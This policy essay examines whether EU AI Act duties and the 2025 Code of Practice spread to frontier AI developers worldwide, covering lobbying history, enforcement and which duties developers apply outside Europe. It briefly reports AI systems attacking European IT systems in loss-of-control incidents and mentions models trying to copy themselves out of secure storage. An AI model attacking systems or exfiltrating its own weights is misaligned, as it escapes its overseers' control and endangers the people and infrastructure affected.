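# EU Rulemaking as a Route to Binding Duties on Frontier AI Developers: The Brussels Effect in AI Safety Advocacy

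## What the Brussels effect is and what the AI Act asks of frontier developers

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU, either because firms choose to follow them elsewhere or because other governments copy them into their own law. The idea came from research on trade, consumer protection and privacy, and now also features in debates about artificial intelligence.

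A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some people who fear that such models could cause a catastrophe want these frontier developers to have legally enforceable safety duties, but they have limited money and staff to campaign for them. The EU's AI Act already imposes such duties on any frontier developer that offers its models in Europe. If developers followed the same rules in California or Beijing, a campaign in Brussels could change their conduct where EU law has no force. Should advocates therefore put their effort into EU law?

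In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) studied the AI Act as the European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed it in 2021. They tentatively concluded that parts of it would probably spread abroad, both through companies and through foreign legislatures. If so, they reasoned, the quality of the EU's rules matters to everyone. Their forecast does not apply directly to frontier models, because they expected the strongest effect for products such as medical devices and some software for managing workers, and the 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models. They foresaw that legislators might add some.

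### Two ways for a rule to travel

In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the law professor Anu Bradford argued that the EU exports its standards without needing treaties or other nations' cooperation. *Exporting Standards* (2014), her later version of the argument, separates two effects.

In the de facto Brussels effect, firms apply an EU rule outside the EU even though no law there requires it. A company that sells in many countries has to meet the EU's standard to sell in Europe, and then finds it cheaper or simpler to meet that standard everywhere. The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Many large companies from outside the EU follow it across all their operations, according to Columbia Business School's *Hey US Tech Here Comes Brussels Effect*.

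The de jure effect occurs when other governments adopt rules modelled on the EU's. In Bradford's original account, this follows from the de facto effect because exporters that have already paid to meet the European standard lobby their own governments to impose it on domestic competitors, who would otherwise have lower costs. In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) added that EU rules are detailed and exist in many languages, so a government with a small civil service can use them as a template. Siegmann and Anderljung list two further channels, the EU's work in international bodies and the conditions it attaches to trade.

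Observers disagree about how voluntary the Brussels effect is. Bradford holds that the EU coerces nobody, since companies adjust to keep access to a market that is worth more to them than the cost of complying. The think tank ITIF disagrees in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), which describes countries from Colombia to South Korea aligning their privacy rules with Europe's and treats market access as a form of pressure that leaves the people affected without a democratic say.

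For someone who wants binding duties, the two effects differ considerably in value. A firm that voluntarily follows a European rule in the United States can stop at any time, and no American regulator can make it continue. If another government enacts the rule, that government can enforce it. But Bradford found that other governments often do not enact EU rules, even though much of global business follows them.

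### Bradford's five conditions

Not every EU rule spreads. Bradford sets out five conditions, and all of them have to hold.

The first is market size. How much a firm sells in Europe, compared with what it sells or could sell elsewhere, matters more than the size of the European economy. For example, an EU directive on scrapped vehicles regulates recyclable parts and toxic heavy metals in cars. Korean and Japanese manufacturers, which had a strong presence in Europe, adjusted to it. American manufacturers sold almost no cars there, so the directive hardly affected them.

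A large market gives a jurisdiction influence abroad only if the jurisdiction also has regulatory capacity and the political will to write strict standards. Regulatory capacity means institutions with the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish firms that ignore them, if necessary by excluding them from the market. A firm that wants a single worldwide standard will build to the strictest one it faces, so a lax European rule would have no influence abroad. The EU sets the worldwide standard only where no other jurisdiction is stricter. If two jurisdictions are each stricter on different points, a firm that cannot separate its markets may have to meet a combination tougher than either.

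The fourth condition is that the target of the rule cannot easily move. Consumers mostly stay where they are, but capital moves easily, so Bradford expects a heavy European tax on financial transactions to push trading to other centres rather than set a world standard.

These four conditions give the EU power only over what foreign firms sell in Europe. Whether a firm also follows EU rules elsewhere depends on the fifth condition, which Bradford calls non-divisibility, meaning that the firm cannot easily split its products or conduct by region. Some of the reasons Bradford gives are legal, as with a global merger, which companies cannot complete in one country and abandon in another. Others are technical, as when engineers build privacy protection into the basic design of a product. Often the reason is cost, because one production line is cheaper than two. Reputation can also matter, since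 a company may not want to tell customers in one country that it gives customers in another better protection.

The conditions give a mixed picture for AI, even before considering how companies behave. The AI Act's duties apply to anyone supplying the European market, and European users won't move with a developer, so it cannot avoid the duties by relocating its laboratory. It can still withhold a model from Europe, and the American carmakers show that some firms can do without the market. On divisibility, Siegmann and Anderljung describe the cost of "early forking", where developers change a basic feature early in development and then maintain two versions of the technology. This cost is high if the change affects how a model is trained, but close to nothing if it only adds a notice on a screen. Developers may therefore apply some of the Act's duties worldwide and others only in Europe.

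### The duties in the AI Act

Most of the AI Act concerns particular uses of AI. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. The important part for frontier developers is a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into their products. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rough test, under which a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

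Article 2 of the regulation, archived in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), applies the chapter to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. "Placing on the market" means first making the model available in the EU in the course of business, whether for money or free of charge. A company from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before doing so. A developer that keeps the model itself private and sells only a chatbot built on it is also covered. The European Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), explains that when a company builds its model into a product and offers that product on the market, the model counts as placed there too.

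The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. This exclusion matters for catastrophic risk because a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model, give the firms that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model presents systemic risk.

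Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that can arise from the most capable models. A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 FLOPs a second, would reach the threshold after running continuously for about twelve days.

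A provider whose model crosses the threshold may contest the presumption by arguing that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The Commission may designate models below the threshold that do present systemic risk, and it can amend the threshold as hardware and training methods improve. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it, so notice may be due well before release.

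Article 55 then places four groups of duties on providers of models with systemic risk:

- They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level" that may stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay.
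- They must protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, with adequate cybersecurity.

These risks include several that matter most to AI safety advocates. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, and cyber offence among them. Article 55 is nonetheless worded very generally. It does not require a permit before release or set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, and words such as "adequate" leave much to interpretation. The phrase "at Union level" also shows that legislators wrote the duty to protect Europe. The rest of the world benefits only to the extent that measures protecting Europeans also protect other people. Securing a model against theft plausibly protects people everywhere, but a filter that runs only for European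 users does not.

### Who fills in the detail

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, helps turn these general words into something a company can follow. It is part of the Commission, not an independent agency, and the Act treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes the Office's preferred method as "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss with a provider how it assesses and reduces risk. The Commission can also back up these talks with formal powers, including fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

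The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act, including safety measures for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign still have these duties and must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. According to the European Commission, most providers of the most advanced models have signed.

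The Code is meant as a stopgap until there are harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies draft at the Commission's request. A company that meets a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the law, but following the Code does not create that presumption. The Commission had still not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that the Parliament's research service keeps up to date. So for now, most of the practical detail about the duties is in the Code. The AI Office can promote revisions to it without new legislation, so the Code is easier to improve or weaken than the Act.

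### From proposal to enforcement

The rules took more than five years to go from a proposal to something the Commission could enforce.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act, without a chapter on general-purpose models. |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the final Act. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament have added the chapter. |
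| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force, with most duties to follow in stages. |
| July 2025 | The Code of Practice appears. |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for newly released general-purpose models. Providers of models already on the market have until 2027. |
| 29 May 2026 | The Council and the Parliament adopt the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the rules for high-risk systems. |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. |

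The chapter that now matters most to frontier developers was thus added late to a law about something else. The 2026 postponement concerned a different part of the Act, the high-risk rules. While the Omnibus was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that delaying those rules would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. Those powers began on schedule.

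### Five links from a European rule to a lower risk

For EU law to make frontier AI safer worldwide, five things have to happen:

1. The EU writes a rule that asks for something useful.
2. The rule survives later amendment, delay and reinterpretation.
3. The Commission enforces it, or companies at least expect that it will.
4. Developers change what they do outside Europe as well, by choice or because another government has copied the rule.
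5. The changed conduct reduces the risk of catastrophe.

Bradford's theory bears mainly on the fourth link, though regulatory capacity and the will to be strict also affect how rules are written and enforced. The theory does not address the fifth link, because Bradford set out to explain how strict standards spread and explicitly left aside whether they are desirable. A paperwork requirement could meet all five conditions and spread to every country without reducing the danger.

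If each link depends on the ones before it, the chance that the whole chain holds is the product of the chances for each:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Here p₁ is the chance that the EU writes a useful rule, p₂ the chance that the rule survives once written, and so on. If, purely for illustration, every link has an 80% chance, the whole chain holds about 33% of the time. If the fourth link falls to 10% because developers can easily confine their compliance to Europe, the total drops to about 4%. Perfect enforcement would then raise the total only to about 5%, whereas raising the fourth link to 20% would double it to about 8%. Advocates may therefore achieve little by drafting better amendments if the main problem is what companies do outside Europe.

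The formula simplifies in several ways. Most links hold to a degree, but the formula treats each as either holding or breaking. Companies sometimes act ahead of enforcement, as the Code's signatories did before the Commission could fine them. Some measures also partly bypass the fourth link, because a developer that tests a model thoroughly for the European market learns about the same dangers in the model it sells in America. Finally, if other countries came to regard a European law as a mistake, they could adopt weaker rules than they otherwise would have, and the formula cannot represent this because a product of probabilities is never negative.

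## The case for working on EU rules, and what advocates have achieved

Siegmann and Anderljung studied the Brussels effect because they wanted to know whether people worried about advanced AI should work on EU policy. The argument for doing so had four premises: EU rules will affect how companies develop and use advanced AI, at least in Europe; advocates can improve those rules; the rules will spread beyond Europe; and, if all of this holds, people who want to shape AI's effect on the world should try to influence the rules. They were unsure mainly about the third premise, so they tested it. They also had some doubt about the fourth, since the same effort might do more good elsewhere if advocates can improve EU rules only slightly.

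They were about 75% confident that a stronger Brussels effect would be a good thing. It would give companies a reason to meet the strictest rules instead of seeking out the laxest, and governments could regulate with less fear of handicapping their own industry. But a rule that everyone follows is hard to correct and leaves fewer places to try something different. A stronger effect might also constrain American developers more than Chinese ones. They were more confident about improving EU rules, which would help Europeans even if nobody else followed them.

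Much of this debate took place in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how they can do the most good. *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes*, an essay from that debate, lists four ways in which EU policy could matter abroad. One is the Brussels effect. Another is copying, which overlaps with the de jure effect: busy officials elsewhere borrow a text that Europe has already tried, and can blame the EU if it goes wrong. European diplomacy and example may also change what other governments regard as normal. Finally, advocates can use Europe as a testing ground, learning which rules work and who objects to them before proposing them in the United States, Britain or China. The essay nevertheless says that the EU was probably already getting enough attention.

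Others thought working on EU rules was worthwhile because of the timing. Legislators were about to define terms such as "robustness" and "general purpose", and those definitions might shape industry practice for decades. Only about five effective altruists were working full-time on EU AI governance in early 2022, so one more might make a difference.

### Early objections

Whether Europe matters depends on how AI develops, according to *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories*, which applies Bradford's five conditions to two scenarios. If private companies improve their models step by step and sell them widely, all five conditions hold. If instead governments and a few companies race for a sudden breakthrough, three of them fail:

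- The European market is no longer large enough to matter, because the winner gains so much that it can afford to forgo it.
- The EU lacks the capacity to regulate, because member states block rules that conflict with their national interests.
- Developers do move, because those that European rules slow down lose to those that leave.

So far companies have kept releasing models and selling them in Europe, which is closer to the first scenario. But many safety advocates fear the second most, so EU rules might lose their force just when advocates need them. A related objection is that a military project could build the most dangerous systems, and the AI Act excludes military uses.

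Another worry is that a bad rule spreads as readily as a good one. Burns (2024), in *The Real "Brussels Effect" and Responsible Global Use of AI*, warned that the Act's flaws could help export dangerous AI to the Global South and damage democracy there. Safety advocates worried instead about an AI equivalent of the cookie banner, which spread from Europe and which people click away without reading. It might be a form on which a developer ticks a box to confirm that its model is safe. Other governments could easily copy such a form, and the pressure for a real rule would fade. This is a reason to work on the content of EU rules before trying to spread them, but that only helps if advocates can change the content.

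### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI, so it did not clearly cover models without a fixed use. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) draws on Council minutes showing that the Commission at first saw no need even to define general-purpose AI, "as only high-risk use is regulated".

The term "general-purpose AI" entered the draft AI Act in November 2021, when Slovenia held the Council's rotating presidency. Slovenia's proposed Article 52a exempted general-purpose systems from the Act unless someone combined them with a high-risk application (Open Future, *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope*, 2021). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, responded to these drafts in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), which urged legislators to prepare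 the Act for rapid technological change.

France took over the presidency in 2022 and reversed the approach. It proposed that providers of general-purpose systems assess their own compliance with a lighter version of the high-risk rules. The Commission now agreed that the Act should cover these systems. Other governments were divided.

Companies objected at once. Google told the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden" to providers of general-purpose AI, according to Schyns, and Microsoft saw no need for a section on such systems. Both wanted the duties to fall on whoever adapted a model for a risky use. The US government sent an informal paper making much the same argument. The Council's common position, adopted in December 2022, left the Commission to define the duties later in implementing acts, as Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* notes.

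OpenAI had already released ChatGPT on 30 November. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who led its work on the Act, proposed classing systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Parliament had retreated from this by June. Its final position created a separate category of "foundation models", whose providers would have to show how they dealt with reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

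Groups with very different concerns wanted rules of this kind. In the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*, researchers from AI Now, the Distributed AI Research Institute and Mozilla, whose work is mostly about present harms, argued against any exemption for general-purpose AI. More than 50 institutions and individuals signed it. For the final negotiations, the Future of Life Institute (2023) made recommendations on the definition, third-party assessments and a European AI Office. The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, catalogued the risks of the most advanced models and estimated that about ten providers would fall into a top tier.

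By October the negotiators were considering such a tier. It would have subjected "very capable foundation models" to regular external vetting, including checks by independent auditors, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Google wanted the negotiators to reject the tier, while Microsoft preferred duties for the top tier only.

### Three governments against binding duties

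In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to remove the AI Act's binding duties on foundation models. In a joint paper, they supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed "un-tested norms", according to Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). They argued that the Act should regulate the application of AI, not the technology. The codes would have carried no sanctions, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

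American companies had been making similar arguments for over a year, but the governments were largely concerned about European companies. France had high hopes for Mistral AI, a start-up that had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding, and Germany had its own start-up, Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and a co-founding adviser of Mistral, wrote that Parliament's rules would effectively ban European language models. Unlike Google, a European start-up could present itself as the victim of a rule meant for Silicon Valley.

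Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting because of the three governments' position. On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would be "a historic failure".

The December compromise kept the binding duties and reserved the heavier ones for models with systemic risk. The three governments got their codes, but as a way of meeting legal duties rather than replacing them. The compromise dropped the independent auditors, so Article 55 does not require them.

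The best evidence of advocates' influence on the Act's text is its definition of general-purpose AI. Mozilla (2022) compared the drafts then in circulation and found that the Council's October 2022 version listed functions such as image and speech recognition, whereas researchers from the Future of Life Institute and University College London proposed a system that can accomplish, or be adapted to accomplish, "a range of distinct tasks". The final Act's definition has nearly the same phrase, "a wide range of distinct tasks". The resemblance suggests influence, but the drafters may have got the phrase elsewhere, and a definition imposes no duties.

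There are good explanations other than advocacy for the duties themselves. ChatGPT made general-purpose AI hard for politicians to ignore. Legislators were also in a hurry because their mandates ended in spring 2024, and "everyone was keen to pass a law fast", as Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* puts it.

The order of events is consistent with advocates having had some influence. France proposed its duties about half a year before ChatGPT appeared, so the chatbot cannot have caused the Council's change of course in 2022. Safety groups were among the few outsiders then arguing for inclusion, and early attention to a neglected clause may have had more effect than the same effort a year later. But no published document shows that France acted on their advice. The record shows only that they made proposals, that some of these resemble the outcome, and that at least one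 important request, for outside assessment, failed.

### Drafting the Code of Practice

The Code gave advocates a second chance to shape the duties. Work on it began on 30 September 2024. The Commission appointed 13 experts to lead the process, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. Independent experts chaired four working groups and published a first draft on 14 November for discussion with about 1,000 stakeholders, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned publicly of catastrophic risk, chaired the group on technical risk mitigation. Markus Anderljung, co-author of the 2022 forecast, was a vice-chair of the group on governance.

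The strongest evidence that people from the safety field shaped the Code is that some of them served as chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote the drafts. They did so as independent experts, not as delegates of a campaign. Participation alone is much weaker evidence, because a thousand stakeholders cannot all have changed the text.

Companies criticized the second draft in early 2025. Meta called it "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code, according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025).

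The third draft appeared in March 2025, and participants had until the 30th to comment (Digital Watch, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The first draft had put large-scale discrimination on the same list as cyber offence and loss of control. The third required companies to assess four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights to a list of risks that companies only had to consider.

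That was roughly the list that people worried about catastrophe would have chosen, and fundamental rights groups protested. In a joint letter, the digital rights organisation CDT (2025) and its allies pointed out that the Act gives model providers a particular responsibility towards the firms that build on their models. They also argued that providers could identify such hazards in practice, since the engineering consortium MLCommons had already drawn up a taxonomy of them. But the shorter list also suited companies, because it gave them less to assess, so it is hard to tell whose preference prevailed.

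The drafting was least open in its last months. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. Other critics thought the process was open enough but too fast and too technical to follow, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

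The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, after three drafts and a delay from May, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. The Code kept the four compulsory risks and added a procedure that companies must use to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. It also asks signatories to let independent external evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The Code therefore restored part of what the Future of Life Institute had requested in 2023, though it is voluntary and allows exceptions.

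### What each side could spend

Industry had far more access than its critics throughout. The table gives the lobby meetings on AI that Schyns and Corporate Europe Observatory counted.

| Meetings on AI | Total | With companies and trade associations | With civil society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEPs, up to mid-January 2023 | 1,012 | 56% | 13% |
| MEPs, 2023 (data to October) | 277 | 185 | about one in ten |
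| Senior Commission officials, 2023 | 97 | 84 | 12 |

Google had 28 meetings with MEPs in the first period. The consumer organisation BEUC had 18 and the network European Digital Rights had 11, but no group focused on catastrophic risk was among the ten most frequent visitors. These counts are incomplete because Council diplomats and most MEPs do not have to report their meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, but it took the figures from public records.

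The technology industry's spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. There is no equivalent total for safety groups. About five effective altruists worked on EU AI governance in early 2022. At a generous €200,000 each per year, they would have cost about €1 million, or about 1% of the industry's spending in 2021. The comparison is rough because the industry figure covers every digital law and other groups also lobbied on AI.

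The money paid for detailed drafting as well as access. During the final negotiations, Meta sent governments a 134-page document that set out the three institutions' positions on dozens of articles next to its own preferred wording. A small non-profit cannot produce a document like that. The EU still adopted binding duties for general-purpose models, which suggests that money had less influence on a question that had become politically prominent. It may have had more influence on technical points such as independent auditors.

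### The charge of undue influence

Some critics still think that the safety groups have too much influence, through ideas and personnel more than money. The think tank CEPS (2024) wrote that longtermists, who give priority to the far future, would rather discuss hypothetical human extinction than regulate the AI that hospitals and employers use today, and that they want "the opposite of an AI Act". The history of the model rules doesn't fit this well, since the Future of Life Institute campaigned to extend the Act to more systems. A stronger criticism is about priorities. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but argues that the longtermist framing avoids democratic questions that go beyond technology. Corporate Europe Observatory adds that talk of existential risk helped technology companies gain access to politicians and draw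 attention away from the harm their products were already doing.

Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, blame technology executives. They object that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated these executives' speculation about superintelligence. More than 200 scientists and scholars have signed a letter asking her to retract it.

The most specific allegation is that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism and that the movement's focus on catastrophe is increasingly influential there (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*). This was partly deliberate, as effective altruists encouraged one another to apply when the Office planned to hire about 100 people, most of them from outside the Commission department that runs it, and described this as the largest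 opportunity for impact. Such links do not show that an official favours the movement over the law, and few people outside it had specialised in the dangers of frontier models. But officials must decide which risks to examine first, and a unit that recruits heavily from one school of thought may overlook risks that people with other views would notice.

Safety groups reply that events have proved them right. An open letter from The Future Society and two other organisations, summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), cites models that acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities in 2026 and AI systems that attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. Loss of control is no longer hypothetical, as it may have been when CEPS dismissed such concerns in 2024. The incidents do not settle how much attention discrimination deserves in comparison, and by September 2026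 the debate over AI risk was becoming divisive, according to CEPS's *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks* (2026).

People from both camps now hold official posts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a longtime researcher on existential risk, chairs the scientific panel that advises on general-purpose models. Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society, is its vice-chair. In November 2026 the Act's advisory forum, which represents companies and civil society, elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as co-chair for its non-commercial members.

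## When developers apply European duties worldwide, and when only in Europe

The EU duties bind a developer only for models that it places on the European market. Whether people elsewhere benefit depends on what the developer does with the same models in other countries, and it may choose differently for each duty.

### The five conditions applied to frontier developers

Europe is a big market for at least one frontier developer. ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to 31 March 2026, equal to about 35% of the EU's roughly 450 million people, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI had to declare the figure under the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law on online platforms. Based on that figure, the Commission placed ChatGPT under the law's heaviest duties on 31 August, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules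 after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

European revenue is harder to establish. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* calls EU countries some of the company's top markets for subscribers but gives no revenue figure. Even a modest share would make leaving expensive. If a large developer earned 15% of its revenue in Europe, the maximum fine under the rules for general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide turnover, would cost it a fifth of one year's European revenue, while leaving would cost it all of that revenue every year.

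The EU is also stricter overall than any American state. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that no state law covers as many models, or as many kinds of risk and harm, as the EU's rules do. But the states are stricter on some points, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. For example, California makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, while the Code calls for a published summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. A developer that wants a single worldwide procedure has to combine the EU and state requirements, as Bradford predicted for jurisdictions that are each stricter on different points.

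Bradford's condition that targets be immobile holds, but regulatory capacity is less certain. The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026, so developers' earlier conduct reflects what they expected the Commission to do. The answer varies most for the remaining condition, non-divisibility.

### What a developer can do

A developer that faces a European duty can comply everywhere, keep a separate version or procedure for Europe, launch in Europe later, or stay out.

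The choice between complying everywhere and keeping Europe separate comes down to two costs. Let w be the cost of extending the European practice to the rest of the world, which includes slower launches and customers who leave for a less restrictive rival. Let s be the cost of keeping Europe separate, which includes building, testing and maintaining a second version. The developer extends the practice if

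w < s

Suppose, for illustration, that keeping a second version would cost a developer $5 million a year. If selling the more cautious European version everywhere would lose the developer $20 million a year in sales outside Europe, it will keep two versions. If the loss would be only $1 million a year, it will sell the European version everywhere.

A developer has more reason to offer a single version worldwide if California has a similar law, because it then has to do much of the work anyway. The same is true if multinational customers want the same model in every office. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that foundation models might spread some European rules even if the rules placed no duties on the models' developers, because those developers would want products built on their models to meet EU requirements by default.

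Delaying a European launch costs a developer least when the duty takes a few weeks of work and needs no redesign. The developer loses some European income but can start selling everywhere else. Leaving Europe makes sense only if compliance costs more than the profit earned there, which is more likely for a company that gives its models away than for one that sells subscriptions to millions of Europeans.

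### Which duties travel

Developers usually use the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to serve users in many countries, so a duty that applies to the weights is hard to confine to Europe. Duties that apply to filings or to the software around the model are easier to confine. The last column of the table is a judgement based on how developers build and serve models.

| Duty | What it attaches to | How a developer could confine it to Europe | Likely reach |
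| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-release evaluation | The trained model | Release elsewhere first and finish the tests before the European launch | The findings apply worldwide, but the tests may come after release elsewhere |
| Risk mitigation built into the model | The weights | Train a less restricted version for other markets | Mostly worldwide |
| Security of model weights | Every stored copy of the weights | Offer Europe a different model and protect only that one | Worldwide for any model sold in Europe |
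| Incident reporting | A filing with the AI Office | Report only to the AI Office | Detection worldwide, reports only in Europe |
| Documentation | Records about the model | Give the records only to the AI Office and European customers | Written once, read mainly in Europe |
| Deployment safeguards | Filters, monitoring and account checks around the model | Switch them off for users elsewhere | Easy to confine |

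Evaluation before a European release may not fully protect users elsewhere. According to METR, the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release. A developer that wanted to launch quickly could release the model in America immediately and in Europe four weeks later. Americans would still benefit from any findings, but only after using the model for a month without them.

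Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) sets the companies' own policies beside the Code, which calls for mitigation "along the entire model lifecycle". How hard it is to limit a mitigation to Europe depends on the method. A developer that removes dangerous biology from the training data would need a second full training run to offer a version that still has the knowledge. Teaching a finished model to refuse dangerous requests costs much less, and the developer can simply skip that step for another version. According to METR, developers may have "helpful only" versions with minimal safeguards, which evaluators use to see what a model can really do. A less restricted version may therefore already exist, and the developer's main reasons for not selling it would be its reputation, its liability and its own view of the danger.

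Security is the clearest case of a European duty that applies worldwide in practice. Someone who steals the weights from a data centre in Texas has the same model that Europeans use, so protecting only the European copies would not keep the model secure. The Code requires developers to defend at least against non-state outsiders and against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out.

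The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents run from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. To meet them, a developer needs staff who can detect and classify incidents quickly, and those staff would have little reason to ignore an incident because it began outside Europe. The report goes to the AI Office, however, so a regulator in India would learn nothing from it unless the Office or the developer passed it on.

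Deployment safeguards are the easiest to confine to Europe. They matter a great deal for preventing misuse, since a filter may stop a model from helping someone build a weapon. But the Act's wording supports a legal argument for running them everywhere. It requires developers to deal with systemic risks "at Union level", and someone on another continent could use a model to attack a European hospital or to develop a pathogen that reaches Europe. A filter that covers only European users does little to prevent either. If the Commission reads the duty as covering such threats, developers may have to run safeguards worldwide, which would also protect people outside Europe, whatever the market incentives. The argument is weaker for harms that stay local, such as manipulation of voters in a non-European election.

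A single probability for the fourth link in the chain therefore doesn't show how much the probability varies between duties. It may be close to one for weight security and close to zero for sending a report to a foreign regulator.

### Who signed the Code

Signing the Code commits a developer to little outside Europe, but it shows which companies chose to cooperate with the Commission. Kroet (2025) reports that some 26 companies were among the first to sign in August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Every company that Kroet mentioned by name is still on the list.

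The companies had reasons unrelated to users outside Europe for signing the EU code of practice. Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", according to TechInformed. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. For people worried about catastrophe, xAI accepted the chapter that matters most.

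Meta refused the whole Code, arguing that it restricted innovation and that Europe was heading down the wrong path. METR still described Meta as a non-signatory in late July 2026. *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) reports that a few days later Meta accepted a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content. Accepting that code does not affect Meta's position on safety.

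No Chinese developer is on the Commission's list, so the Code gives no evidence about how such companies intend to comply with the Act.

### What the companies' safety frameworks show

The developers' own documents are better evidence of what happens outside Europe. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the new laws (OpenAI, 2026). The document serves as both the framework California requires and the public summary of the framework the Code requires.

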